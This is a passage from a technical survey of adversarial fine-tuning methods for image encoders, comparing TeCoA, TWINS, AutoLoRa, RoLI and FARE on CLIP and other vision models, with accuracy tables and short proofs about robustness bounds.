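The repository of Mao and colleagues lists average accuracies for CLIP ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models:

| Adaptation | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 64.56% | 6.57% |
| Full fine-tuning, standard adversarial training | 18.49% | 10.62% |
| TeCoA, visual prompts | 53.00% | 32.00% |
| TeCoA, full fine-tuning | 55.97% | 38.18% |

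The table omits the test attack and its budget, so these robust accuracies cannot be compared with those in other papers. The gain of 31.6 points for full fine-tuning is consistent with the average improvement of "over 31 points" that the 2022 paper reports across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. That average is not entirely zero-shot, because ImageNet was the training set. Mao and Yang's poster reports an average gain of 24% over 16 datasets and does not explain the difference.

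Standard adversarial training did badly, although it probably did make the encoder much harder to perturb. Its model kept 57% of its clean accuracy under attack, compared with 68% for TeCoA and 10% for the original CLIP. But the model lost the match between images and texts, without which even a clean image gets the wrong label. Xu and Sun (2025), in a review of eight papers on CLIP's robustness, likewise describe TeCoA as a way to protect the alignment of vision and language.

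Mao and colleagues also tried contrastive losses without text. Zhou and colleagues describe two, one that compares the attacked image's embedding with the clean image's and one that compares it with one-hot labels, and report that TeCoA outperformed both. Later methods resembling the first did well without text by keeping attacked images near their *original* CLIP embeddings.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reran TeCoA for *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, and got a less favourable result. They fine-tuned the same CLIP model on TinyImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, and tested it on that dataset and 15 others. Both attacks had a budget of 1/255:

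| Adaptation | Clean accuracy | Under PGD-10 | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 59.98% | 17.38% | 1.74% |
| Ordinary full fine-tuning | 54.76% | 13.79% | not reported |
| TeCoA, full fine-tuning | 46.99% | 26.96% | 10.33% |
| TeCoA, visual prompts | 28.50% | 18.27% | not reported |

Even at this small perturbation budget, AutoAttack reduced the original CLIP's robust accuracy to almost zero. TeCoA scores nine or ten percentage points higher than the original under both AutoAttack and PGD-10, but its robust accuracy is more than twice as high under PGD-10 as under AutoAttack.

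Robustness also transferred unevenly. With fine-tuning, accuracy under PGD-10 rose from 8.98% to 28.13% on Pets but fell from 42.18% to 40.82% on CIFAR-10.

The smaller training set probably explains much of the gap from Mao and colleagues' 38.18%. A harsher test attack doesn't seem to explain it, since the original CLIP scored higher in Wang and colleagues' PGD-10 test than in the repository's table. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 instead, which has 100 classes of even smaller images, TeCoA's average under the same attack fell to about 21%. These datasets differ in resolution, number of images and number of classes, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

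### Full fine-tuning against visual prompts

Wang and colleagues tested several visual prompts. These included the usual extra vectors inside the encoder and a learned pattern the size of the image, which the method adds to the pixels. CLIP's own weights stay frozen.

Mao and colleagues found that prompts worked better than full fine-tuning when the loss did not use text, and that full fine-tuning worked better when it did. A plausible reason is that full fine-tuning without text guidance can pull the image encoder away from the text embeddings, while a prompt can do only limited damage. When the text embeddings are the training target, limiting the changes matters less, and the extra freedom of full fine-tuning helps the encoder resist attacks.

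It is less certain how much worse prompts perform than full fine-tuning. In the repository's figures, they achieve about 80% of the robustness gain of full fine-tuning and lose only three more points of clean accuracy. In the TinyImageNet experiment, they halved clean accuracy and beat the undefended model by less than a point under PGD-10. They took 364 seconds per epoch, against 551 for full fine-tuning, but saving a third of the time doesn't make up for such poor results.

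### Directions that the training classes leave free

Schlarmann and colleagues identified two structural problems with the TeCoA loss. One is that it compares images only with the texts of the training classes, so fine-tuning can distort an embedding relative to any other text in ways that may not affect the loss.

We can see how by adding a fourth dimension to the vectors of the worked example. "Cat", "dog" and "car" have a 0 there. The texts "kitchen", with vector (0, 0, 0, 1), and "garden", with vector (0, 0, 0, −1), come from a dataset of scenes that fine-tuning never uses. The image is a photograph of a cat in a kitchen.

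| | Embedding | Cosine with "cat" | Cosine with "dog" | TeCoA loss | Cosine with "kitchen" | Cosine with "garden" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | (0.64, 0.48, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | (0.64, 0.48, 0, −0.6) | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.19 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

The loss is identical, but the fine-tuned model places the cat in a garden. This happens without an attack, so it lowers clean accuracy.

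Real embeddings leave plenty of room for this. CLIP ViT-B/32 uses 512 dimensions, and the 200 class texts of TinyImageNet can span at most 200 of them, so no training text has any component in the remaining 312 or more. ImageNet's 1,000 texts could in principle span the whole space. Even then, the loss is already low once the correct text leads by a clear margin, so large changes that preserve this lead have little effect on the loss.

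The accuracy figures fit this account. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned and tested on the same dataset, and there TeCoA *raised* clean accuracy above the original CLIP's, from 59.16% to 63.29% on ImageNet and from 62.28% to 80.01% on CIFAR-100. In the experiment of Wang and colleagues, where nearly all the test datasets were new to the fine-tuned model, clean accuracy fell by 13 points on average. The fall was 8 points on STL-10, which contains everyday animals and vehicles, and 32 points on the satellite images of EuroSAT, from 50.84% to 18.88%. (One result fits less well. Their TeCoA model also lost seven points on TinyImageNet, its own training set, where Zhou and colleagues saw a gain of about the same size.)

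Even ordinary fine-tuning on TinyImageNet lost five of those 13 points, because training on any narrow dataset pulls the model towards it. Adversarial fine-tuning moved the weights further from their original values than ordinary fine-tuning did, which Wang and colleagues interpreted as a stronger form of the same overfitting. Dong and colleagues had interpreted a similar drift in BERT as forgetting.

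Schlarmann and colleagues saw no easy fix within the supervised approach. One later attempt, *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), replaces the class names used in training with detailed captions that describe more of each image.

### The length of the embedding

The other structural problem is that a cosine depends only on direction. If fine-tuning multiplies the embedding of each image by a different positive number, every cosine stays the same, and so does the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding is perpendicular to that embedding, so nothing in the objective restores the embedding's original length if it changes.

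A zero-shot classifier is unaffected, because the cosines it uses stay the same. But large vision-language models take CLIP's output without rescaling it to length 1, and their later layers were trained on embeddings with the original lengths. Suppose the original encoder gives the cat photograph the embedding (8, 6, 0), and the fine-tuned encoder gives it (24, 18, 0). The cosines with "cat" and "dog" are 0.8 and 0.6 in both cases. But if a unit in the next layer computes $\max(0,\; z_1 - z_2 - 3)$ from the embedding z, it outputs 0 for the first embedding and 3 for the second.

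To measure the practical drawbacks, Schlarmann and colleagues trained TeCoA encoders on ImageNet with ten-step PGD and put them into LLaVA-1.5, changing nothing else. They averaged LLaVA's scores over two captioning and two question-answering datasets. They attacked the model with a series of 100-step runs of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD, aimed at several correct captions or answers in turn.

| Image encoder in LLaVA | Clean score | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
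|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |

TeCoA therefore protects a system that it was never trained for, but it makes that system perform much worse on ordinary images. With the 4/255 encoder, LLaVA described an unaltered photograph of a busy city street as people standing in a parking lot.

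The length problem may be the smaller of the two, though these scores do not separate them. Among the four datasets, the largest relative drop was on TextVQA, whose questions require reading text inside the image. With the 4/255 encoder, the clean score fell from 37.1 to 20.7 on TextVQA and from 74.5 to 63.2 on VQAv2, which has more general questions. Training on ImageNet's class names does little to make an encoder preserve the shapes of letters, so lost directions would explain this pattern better than changed lengths, which should affect all four datasets.

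The two problems also need different fixes. Retraining the layers that connect CLIP to the language model could compensate for changed embedding lengths, but it would do little to recover distinctions that the image encoder no longer makes. Schlarmann and colleagues instead trained the encoder to preserve both the direction and the length of the original embedding. LLaVA's clean score with their 2/255 encoder was 71.1.

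## 2023 to 2024: the case that robust pretraining is indispensable

TeCoA starts from an ordinary CLIP model, but by 2023 researchers who wanted a classifier for one fixed task could instead download a ResNet-50 already adversarially trained on ImageNet and fine-tune that. Three groups compared robust and standard starting models that year, and all got better results from the robust ones. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) put this most strongly, writing in *TWINS* that "robust pre-training is indispensable to downstream robustness".

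Their evidence was a comparison of three starting points for a ResNet-50: random weights, standard ImageNet pretraining, and adversarial ImageNet pretraining at 4/255. They then adversarially fine-tuned every weight at 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255:

| Starting point | Caltech256 (varied objects) | CUB-200 (bird species) | Stanford Dogs (breeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
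| Random weights | 48.99% / 31.78% | 12.38% / 3.73% | 7.27% / 3.59% |
| Standard pretraining | 64.66% / 39.86% | 53.30% / 19.68% | 41.99% / 13.32% |
| Robust pretraining | 75.90% / 48.37% | 65.74% / 26.60% | 60.09% / 19.80% |

Starting from robustly pretrained weights gives 6.5 to 8.5 points more robust accuracy than starting from standard pretrained weights. But standard pretraining also improves robust accuracy over random initialization, by about half as much as robust pretraining does on Caltech256, 60% as much on Stanford Dogs and 70% as much on CUB-200. These results show that robust pretraining helps, but not that it is indispensable.

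### TWINS: keeping the statistics of a robust model

Liu and colleagues' method works through batch normalization, a layer that subtracts a mean μ from each feature and divides the result by a standard deviation σ. During training, μ and σ normally come from the current batch of images. The layer also stores long-run averages of both for later use.

TWINS trains two copies of the network that share weights and differ only in normalization. The Frozen Net keeps the mean and standard deviation stored during robust pretraining, while the Adaptive Net computes them from the current batch. TWINS splits each batch of adversarial examples in half, one half for each copy, and minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses. After training, only the Adaptive Net is used. On average over five datasets, TWINS raised clean accuracy by 2.18 points and accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 by 1.21 points over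 plain adversarial fine-tuning.

The method assumes a robustly pretrained model because the stored statistics are supposed to carry robustness over to the new task. When Liu and colleagues replaced these statistics with means of 0 and standard deviations of 1, results got worse. But this version still sometimes beat plain adversarial fine-tuning, as on CIFAR-100, so part of the benefit must come from something other than the stored statistics.

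They traced that part to the gradients. With ordinary batch normalization, doubling a layer's weights leaves its output unchanged and halves its gradient, so gradient size depends on weight size. Fixed statistics remove this dependence. In their measurements, TWINS had much larger gradients without a matching increase in relative noise, and the weights moved away from their starting values faster. That advantage does not require a robust starting model.

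### AutoLoRa: separating the two objectives

Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, computed the gradients of the clean and robustness terms of a TRADES-style loss with respect to the backbone's weights. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was low, so the two terms push the weights in nearly unrelated or even conflicting directions.

Their remedy is to give the clean images their own small set of weights. A LoRA branch adds a low-rank correction BA to the backbone's weights θ, and the loss becomes

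$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_{\theta+BA}(x),y\big)+(1-\lambda_1)L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\theta+BA}(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

Gradients from the clean image x update the branch BA and the head but not the backbone. The backbone learns only from the attacked image x′, partly by matching the branch's predictions, so the branch acts as a teacher. After training, the branch is no longer needed.

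The weights λ₁ and λ₂ depend on the branch's accuracy a on clean training images, with λ₁ = 1 − a and λ₂ = 6a. Accuracy is low early in training, so the loss mostly emphasizes learning the task, and the emphasis on robustness grows as accuracy rises. The perturbation budget stays at 8/255.

All the main experiments use robust ResNets, but a side experiment varied the budget of the pretraining, including a budget of zero, which is standard pretraining. These are the robust accuracies for ResNet-18 under PGD-10 at 8/255:

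| Dataset and fine-tuning method | Standard pretraining | Pretraining at 1/255 | Pretraining at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, TRADES-style | 13.33% | 26.33% | 30.08% |
| CIFAR-100, TWINS | 26.24% | 27.67% | 30.37% |
| CIFAR-100, AutoLoRa | 27.21% | 29.97% | 32.71% |
| DTD (textures), TRADES-style | 7.23% | 23.62% | 23.49% |
| DTD (textures), TWINS | 8.72% | 20.32% | 24.87% |
| DTD (textures), AutoLoRa | 9.63% | 24.41% | 27.34% |

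On CIFAR-100, the fine-tuning method matters as much as the starting model. Switching from the TRADES-style loss to AutoLoRa doubles the robust accuracy reached from a standard model and narrows the gap with the 4/255 model from 16.8 points to 5.5. Part of that improvement may come from better tuning, since Xu and colleagues took the TRADES-style baseline's settings from Liu and colleagues, whose main experiments started from a robust model.

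On the texture dataset, which has only 2,760 training images, no method makes up for standard pretraining. With AutoLoRa, clean accuracy is 26.54% from the standard model and 48.72% from the model pretrained at 4/255. This is better evidence for robust pretraining than the ResNet-50 comparison in *TWINS*, because the result holds across three fine-tuning methods. Pretraining at 1/255 already recovers most of the loss, which is puzzling because a model trained against such small perturbations should have little resistance to 8/255 to pass on. Its features may simply be easier to make robust.

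### Six fine-tuning methods from three starting points

Both of those groups fine-tuned the whole network. Hua and colleagues asked whether parameter-efficient methods also need robust pretraining, and ran the broadest comparison of the period. They tested six methods, ranging from full fine-tuning to linear probing, on two transformers, ViT-B and Swin-B.

The starting points were a standard ImageNet model, a robust ImageNet model trained with PGD-3 at 4/255 and, for ViT-B only, CLIP. Fine-tuning used PGD-7 at 8/255 and lasted 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 40 on Caltech256. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255. For ViT-B:

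| Dataset and start | Full fine-tuning | Adapter | LoRA | Bias-only | Prompts | Linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 87.91 / 50.45 | 64.19 / 29.13 | 82.42 / 47.68 | 56.30 / 31.19 | 68.61 / 31.40 | 52.99 / 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 78.53 / 45.26 | 58.70 / 28.51 | 69.43 / 41.01 | 55.85 / 32.06 | 40.43 / 24.87 | 74.88 / 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 89.32 / 51.62 | 88.17 / 52.63 | 90.03 / 56.28 | 88.29 / 52.94 | 88.64 / 54.25 | 84.42 / 35.81 |
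| Caltech256, standard | 52.82 / 25.91 | 46.24 / 10.94 | 1.01 / 1.07 | 41.07 / 16.07 | 36.94 / 9.89 | 53.80 / 0.50 |
| Caltech256, CLIP | 37.16 / 5.29 | 7.95 / 6.60 | 4.86 / 4.86 | 8.59 / 4.95 | 7.70 / 4.86 | 26.06 / 0.54 |
| Caltech256, robust | 71.01 / 36.68 | 78.11 / 46.51 | 75.22 / 45.16 | 77.09 / 47.19 | 75.54 / 46.79 | 79.35 / 48.22 |

And for Swin-B:

| Dataset and start | Full fine-tuning | Adapter | LoRA | Bias-only | Prompts | Linear probing |
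|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 87.54 / 51.79 | 70.32 / 32.83 | 80.55 / 47.67 | 62.25 / 35.02 | 66.90 / 35.12 | 42.13 / 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 93.02 / 59.12 | 90.23 / 55.70 | 90.02 / 56.88 | 90.25 / 56.94 | 90.24 / 57.38 | 84.16 / 37.30 |
| Caltech256, standard | 62.71 / 34.77 | 41.48 / 10.27 | 0.29 / 0.28 | 1.44 / 1.44 | 45.22 / 18.36 | 25.92 / 0.60 |
| Caltech256, robust | 77.35 / 49.13 | 80.24 / 52.73 | 77.02 / 50.25 | 79.50 / 52.43 | 79.74 / 53.07 | 81.79 / 54.47 |

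Every method does better from a robust start than from a standard one, and Hua and colleagues concluded that a robust pretrained model is necessary. But the size of the advantage varies widely. For ViT-B on CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning reaches 50.45% from a standard start and 51.62% from a robust one, almost no difference. On the same task, a standard start lowers the result by 8.6 points for LoRA and by 22 to 24 points for adapters, bias-only tuning and prompts. On Caltech256, it lowers the result by 10.8 points for full fine-tuning and by more than 30 points for every other method.

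Some of the worst results come from networks that never learned the task, so they don't really measure robustness. On Caltech256, ViT-B tuned with LoRA reaches a robust accuracy of 1.07% when it starts from a standard model and 45.16% when it starts from a robust one. But the standard run's clean accuracy is only 1.01%, and guessing among 257 classes would score about 0.4%. The same is true of Swin-B with LoRA and with bias-only tuning. With CLIP, the value 4.86% appears three times, which suggests networks that give almost every image the same answer. Other researchers later designed LoRA variants specifically for standard starting models.

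CLIP did no better than the standard ImageNet model in nearly every comparison, despite its much larger pretraining dataset. This is compatible with the TeCoA results, because experiments with TeCoA typically used a perturbation budget of 1/255 and kept CLIP's text embeddings as the classifier, while Hua and colleagues gave CLIP a new linear head and attacked it at 8/255.

The best fine-tuning method also depends on whether the pretrained model is robust. Starting from a standard ImageNet model, full fine-tuning gives the highest robust accuracy of the six methods on both datasets and with both networks. Starting from a robust model, full fine-tuning gives the lowest robust accuracy on Caltech256, and linear probing gives the highest.

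### Robust linear initialization

To explain why linear probing did so well there, Hua and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning of the robust models with ordinary images instead of adversarial ones, so any remaining robustness had to come from pretraining. With Swin-B on Caltech256, linear probing kept 47.10% accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255, while full fine-tuning kept 0.16%. Training on adversarial examples raised linear probing's accuracy under attack by only seven points but provided almost all the robustness of full fine-tuning.

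The paper's method, Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI), first freezes the robust backbone and trains the head adversarially. It then starts adversarial fine-tuning from that head instead of a random one, usually with a lower learning rate, so that the early updates do less damage to the robust features. For full fine-tuning of Swin-B, RoLI raised average accuracy over five datasets from 76.28% to 84.01% on clean images and from 40.04% to 46.25% under PGD-10 at 8/255.

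Two thirds of that gain in robust accuracy comes from Stanford Dogs, where accuracy rose from 24.79% to 45.57%. Linear probing alone reached 45.45% there, so the second stage added almost nothing. The photographs in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet, so robust pretraining had already covered the same breeds. The gain on CUB-200 was half a percentage point.

The perturbation budget used in pretraining also limits inherited robustness. On Stanford Dogs, linear probing from the robust model reached 73.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 68.5% for adapters. At 8/255, twice the pretraining budget, linear probing reached only 30.9%, compared with 36.3% for adapters.

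RoLI depends on a robust model by design. If it started from a standard model, its first stage would produce the heads in the last column of each table, which have robust accuracies between 0.00% and 1.62%.

### Why a new head cannot protect a frozen encoder

Those heads had adversarial examples throughout their training and still learned no useful resistance. A small example shows why.

1. Suppose that a frozen encoder gives a photograph of a cat the features (3, 1) and a photograph of a dog the features (1, 3). A head that picks the larger number classifies both correctly.
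2. An attacker changes the pixels within the budget. The cat's features move to (0, 4) and the dog's to (4, 0), and the head gets both wrong.
3. Adversarial training now adjusts the head so that (0, 4) counts as a cat and (4, 0) as a dog. All four points lie on one line, in the order attacked cat, dog, cat, attacked dog. A linear head can only cut that line once, so it cannot get all four right.
4. The remaining solution is to make the attacked cat land near (3, 1) again. That requires changing the encoder, which is frozen.

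A head can still gain some robustness by ignoring the features that an attack changes easily and relying on more stable ones. The near-zero results suggest that standard encoders have few stable features at 8/255. Adapters, LoRA and prompts can change the features somewhat, which fits their intermediate results on CIFAR-10.

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Let g(x) be the encoder's features, $W_j$ the head's weights for class j, and $f(x)_j$ the resulting score. Let Δ be the vector by which an attack moves the features. If the classifier picks class y for the clean image, the attack cannot change its answer as long as every other class j satisfies

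$$\|W_y-W_j\|_2\,\|\Delta\|_2\;<\;f(x)_y-f(x)_j$$

The right side is the lead of class y over class j. The attack changes that lead by $(W_y-W_j)\cdot\Delta$, which can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. In the example, the cat leads by 2 and the weight difference has length √2, so the prediction is safe if the features move by less than about 1.41, but the attack moved them by 4.24. Larger weights wouldn't help, because they increase the lead and the weight difference by the same factor.

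A companion result concerns the loss. For cross-entropy on n images,

$$\text{attacked loss}-\text{clean loss}\;\le\;2\max_j\|W_j\|_2\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

where both losses are averages. The last factor, the adversarial sensitivity score, measures how far an attack can move the features. It needs no labels, so anyone can compute it before training a head.

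Both results show that small feature movements guarantee robustness, but neither shows that large ones imply vulnerability. When Nern and colleagues tested a head on a robust ImageNet encoder with photographs of landscapes and buildings, the criterion guaranteed robustness for 56.2% of the images, but 85.3% withstood the attack. The claim that a head on a sensitive encoder must fail therefore rests on experiments.

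The theory also shows that robust pretraining may not be enough. The same encoder had a sensitivity score of 1.27 on ImageNet but 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing, where the attack reduced the head's accuracy from 87% to zero. After ordinary full fine-tuning, that encoder kept 63.5% accuracy under the same attack. The theorems cover any fixed encoder, but full fine-tuning changes the encoder, so a score measured beforehand reveals little about the result. Nern and colleagues found no link between that score and the results of full fine-tuning.

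Later work supports the narrower point about frozen encoders. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (2025) derives a similar bound from a contrastive loss on attacked images. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that encoders more vulnerable on ImageNet are usually also more vulnerable after linear probing on other datasets. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) applies the same reasoning to speech models, stabilizing the backbone first and then training only a classifier for each new task.

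A 2025 result from Yagoda and colleagues seemed to be an exception until it was re-evaluated. They trained heads on frozen features from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, and reported up to 46.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. When *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) tested that model with an attack designed for classifiers that use random noise, its robust accuracy fell to 17.3%.

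### What standard pretraining leaves mixed together

The bounds take the encoder's sensitivity as given. Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, tried to explain where that sensitivity comes from, using a simplified "sparse coding" model of data. Each input mixes about k of d possible features, with k much smaller than d. A two-layer network predicts a label from the mixture, and each hidden unit stays off unless its input passes a threshold.

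The units in a network can each respond to a single feature or to a blend of several. Both kinds of network can predict almost equally well on clean data, so standard training doesn't favor either, but networks with blended units are more vulnerable to attack. Any feature in a blend can switch the unit on, and the attacker can then exploit the unit's sensitivity to all the others. A unit that responds to only one feature stays off when that feature is absent, so a small perturbation can't affect the output through it.

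In this model, an attack of size ε raises the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{k}$ when every unit responds to one feature. With up to m features per unit, the increase can be of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{mk}$. Adversarial pretraining favours single-feature units, and a new last layer trained on clean data then inherits their robustness.

In their result on standard pretraining, Xing and colleagues proved only that some networks with the lowest possible clean loss are not robust after the last layer is retrained. They did not prove that all such networks fail, or that ordinary training always finds one that does. The theorem also assumes that the first layer stays frozen and the last layer learns from clean data, so it doesn't cover adversarial fine-tuning.

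They pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then retrained only its last layer on the same dataset, using either standard or adversarial training. After standard pretraining, adversarial training of that layer gave 47.7% clean accuracy and 10.9% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. After adversarial pretraining, even standard training of that layer gave 84.7% and 42.9%. They left standard pretraining followed by adversarial fine-tuning for future work.

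*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves a stronger negative result in another simplified setting. The model receives labelled examples of a new task in its input, but its weights never change, so again nothing adapts them to attacks on that task. A standard pretrained transformer of the kind studied cannot reach the best possible robustness, even with unlimited pretraining tasks and examples, but a sufficiently deep adversarially pretrained one approaches it.

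### What the experiments held fixed

For full fine-tuning, the case for robust pretraining therefore rests on the 2023 experiments. Calling robust pretraining "indispensable" is a claim about every way of fine-tuning a standard model, but those experiments tried only a few.

The starting models differed in more than robustness. Hua and colleagues took theirs from public collections, so the standard and robust versions may also have had different training recipes. The ResNet-18 models in *AutoLoRa* are easier to compare because they probably differ only in the pretraining budget. The robust models also received several times as much computation in pretraining. That is reasonable if someone else has already done the pretraining, but it doesn't show what the same computation would achieve if used for longer fine-tuning.

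It is also uncertain how well the standard start was tuned. Hua and colleagues searched for good learning rates but list settings only for the robust start. A standard model may need a different learning rate, and runs that end near chance on clean images often have an unsuitable one. They also compared the starting points using only PGD-10, so the near-tie on CIFAR-10 might look different under AutoAttack.

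The datasets in these papers differed in more than size. CIFAR-10 has about 5,000 training images per class, while Hua and colleagues used 57 per class from Caltech256. A standard model can learn little robustness from so few images. But Caltech256 also resembles ImageNet more closely than CIFAR-10 does, so more of what a robust model learned in pretraining transfers. None of these papers varied the size of a single dataset to separate the two explanations. The length of training also matters. In the later benchmark *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, robust models took the top places after five epochs of full fine-tuning but not after fifty.

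Finally, all three groups trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255 from the first step. A standard model with a random head then has to learn the new classes from images whose perturbations already disrupt its features. If this abrupt start causes the difficulty, starting with smaller perturbations could remove much of it without robust pretraining. In 2025, Ngnawé and colleagues showed that raising the budget gradually recovers much of the lost accuracy.

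## 2024: label-free adversarial fine-tuning of image encoders

In the 2023 experiments, standard models had to learn new classes and robustness at the same time. Schlarmann and colleagues removed the need to learn new classes with FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), which trains CLIP's image encoder to give an attacked image the same embedding that the original encoder gave the clean image. If this works, systems built on CLIP can use the new encoder without any other changes.

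### How FARE works

Training starts with two identical copies of the image encoder. One copy, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, stays frozen, and the other, φ, changes. The loss for an image x is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

and each training step has three parts.

1. The frozen encoder processes the clean image and outputs the target, $\phi_{\text{org}}(x)$.
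2. PGD looks for the perturbation that moves φ(x + δ) furthest from this target. It follows the gradient of the squared distance, whereas the attack in TeCoA follows the gradient of a classification loss.
3. The optimizer adjusts the weights of φ to shorten that distance.

The two copies start out identical, so the gradient at the clean image is zero at first. The attack therefore has to start from a small random displacement, as with TRADES.

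FARE computes its target from the image itself with the original encoder, so it needs neither labels nor a text encoder. The fine-tuned embeddings still match CLIP's text embeddings because the original ones already did. The target must be frozen because, if it came from the encoder being trained, that encoder could reduce the loss to zero by giving every image the same embedding.

FARE also penalizes both distortions that TeCoA's loss can miss. In the earlier examples, stretching (8, 6, 0) to (24, 18, 0) gives a squared distance of 16² + 12² = 400, and moving the cat from the kitchen to the garden gives 1.2² = 1.44.

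### Why small displacements preserve the cosines

Zero-shot classification depends on cosines, while FARE controls distances. Schlarmann and colleagues proved a bound that connects them. Let u be the original embedding of an image, v its new embedding and t the embedding of any text. Then

$$|\cos(v,t)-\cos(u,t)|\;\le\;\min\Big(\frac{2}{\|u\|_2},\frac{2}{\|v\|_2}\Big)\,\|v-u\|_2$$

The proof is short.

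1. The cosine of u with t is the inner product of $u/\|u\|$ with a text vector of length 1. The cosine therefore can't change by more than the length of $u/\|u\|-v/\|v\|$.
2. Adding and subtracting $u/\|v\|$ splits this difference into two parts:
$$\frac{u}{\|u\|}-\frac{v}{\|v\|}=u\Big(\frac{1}{\|u\|}-\frac{1}{\|v\|}\Big)+\frac{u-v}{\|v\|}$$
3. The first part has length $\big|\|v\|-\|u\|\big|/\|v\|$. Two vectors' lengths never differ by more than the distance between the vectors, so this is at most $\|v-u\|/\|v\|$. The second part has exactly that length. Together they give at most $2\|v-u\|/\|v\|$.
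4. Exchanging u and v gives the same bound with $\|u\|$ in the denominator. Both bounds hold, so the smaller one does.

Suppose the original embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 1. Its cosine with any text embedding can then change by at most 2/10 × 1 = 0.2, so a cosine of 0.3 with "dog" would stay between 0.1 and 0.5. The bound is about twice as large as necessary here, because moving a vector of length 10 by 1 turns it by at most 5.7 degrees, which changes a cosine by at most about 0.1.

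The proof doesn't require u and v to come from the same image. The bound still holds if v is the new encoder's embedding of an *attacked* image, so a small FARE loss also protects predictions on attacked images. However, it rarely guarantees that a prediction will stay the same. The correct class's cosine could fall by 0.2 while another class's rises by 0.2, so the guarantee covers only predictions with a lead above 0.4, and CLIP's leads are usually much smaller.

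Schlarmann and colleagues also measured how far embeddings move in practice, on 500 ImageNet validation images. The table gives the average squared distance from the original clean embedding:

| Image encoder | Clean images | Images attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
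| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

For the TeCoA encoders, most of the distance is present before any attack. Their embeddings are hard to perturb, but fine-tuning has moved them away from the ones that other systems were built to use.

### Results inside LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

The main experiments used CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder in both LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned it with FARE for two epochs on ImageNet images, using ten-step PGD at 2/255 or 4/255, the same settings as for their TeCoA encoders. The table extends their LLaVA test of TeCoA, with the same four datasets, to FARE and OpenFlamingo. Each cell gives the average score on clean inputs, under attack at 2/255 and under attack at 4/255:

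| Image encoder | LLaVA-1.5 | OpenFlamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 / 2.25 / 1.0 | 53.0 / 1.0 / 0.4 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 / 28.3 / 19.0 | 46.4 / 17.9 / 13.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 / 33.2 / 20.1 | 51.4 / 19.7 / 11.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 / 33.1 / 24.0 | 41.9 / 16.5 / 13.7 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 / 36.2 / 26.3 | 47.5 / 18.4 / 14.3 |

FARE's clean scores are 5 to 10 points higher than TeCoA's at the same training budget, and its robust scores are usually higher too. Even the FARE encoder trained at 4/255 has higher clean scores than the TeCoA encoder trained at 2/255. TeCoA scores higher in OpenFlamingo when the encoders are trained at 2/255 and attacked at 4/255. It also scores slightly higher on attacked VQAv2 questions in LLaVA with the encoders trained at 4/255 (31.7% against 30.5% under a 4/255 attack).

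FARE still reduces LLaVA's ability to read text in images, though less than TeCoA does. LLaVA's clean TextVQA score was 37.1 with the original encoder, 27.6 with FARE at 4/255, and 20.7 with TeCoA at 4/255.

FARE works in LLaVA, which is a little surprising because FARE's loss covers only the class token, a single vector that represents the whole image. LLaVA reads the vectors for all the image patches from the encoder's second-to-last layer, and neither the loss nor the theorem directly constrains those vectors. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including every token in the loss, which took more memory and compute without improving the results.

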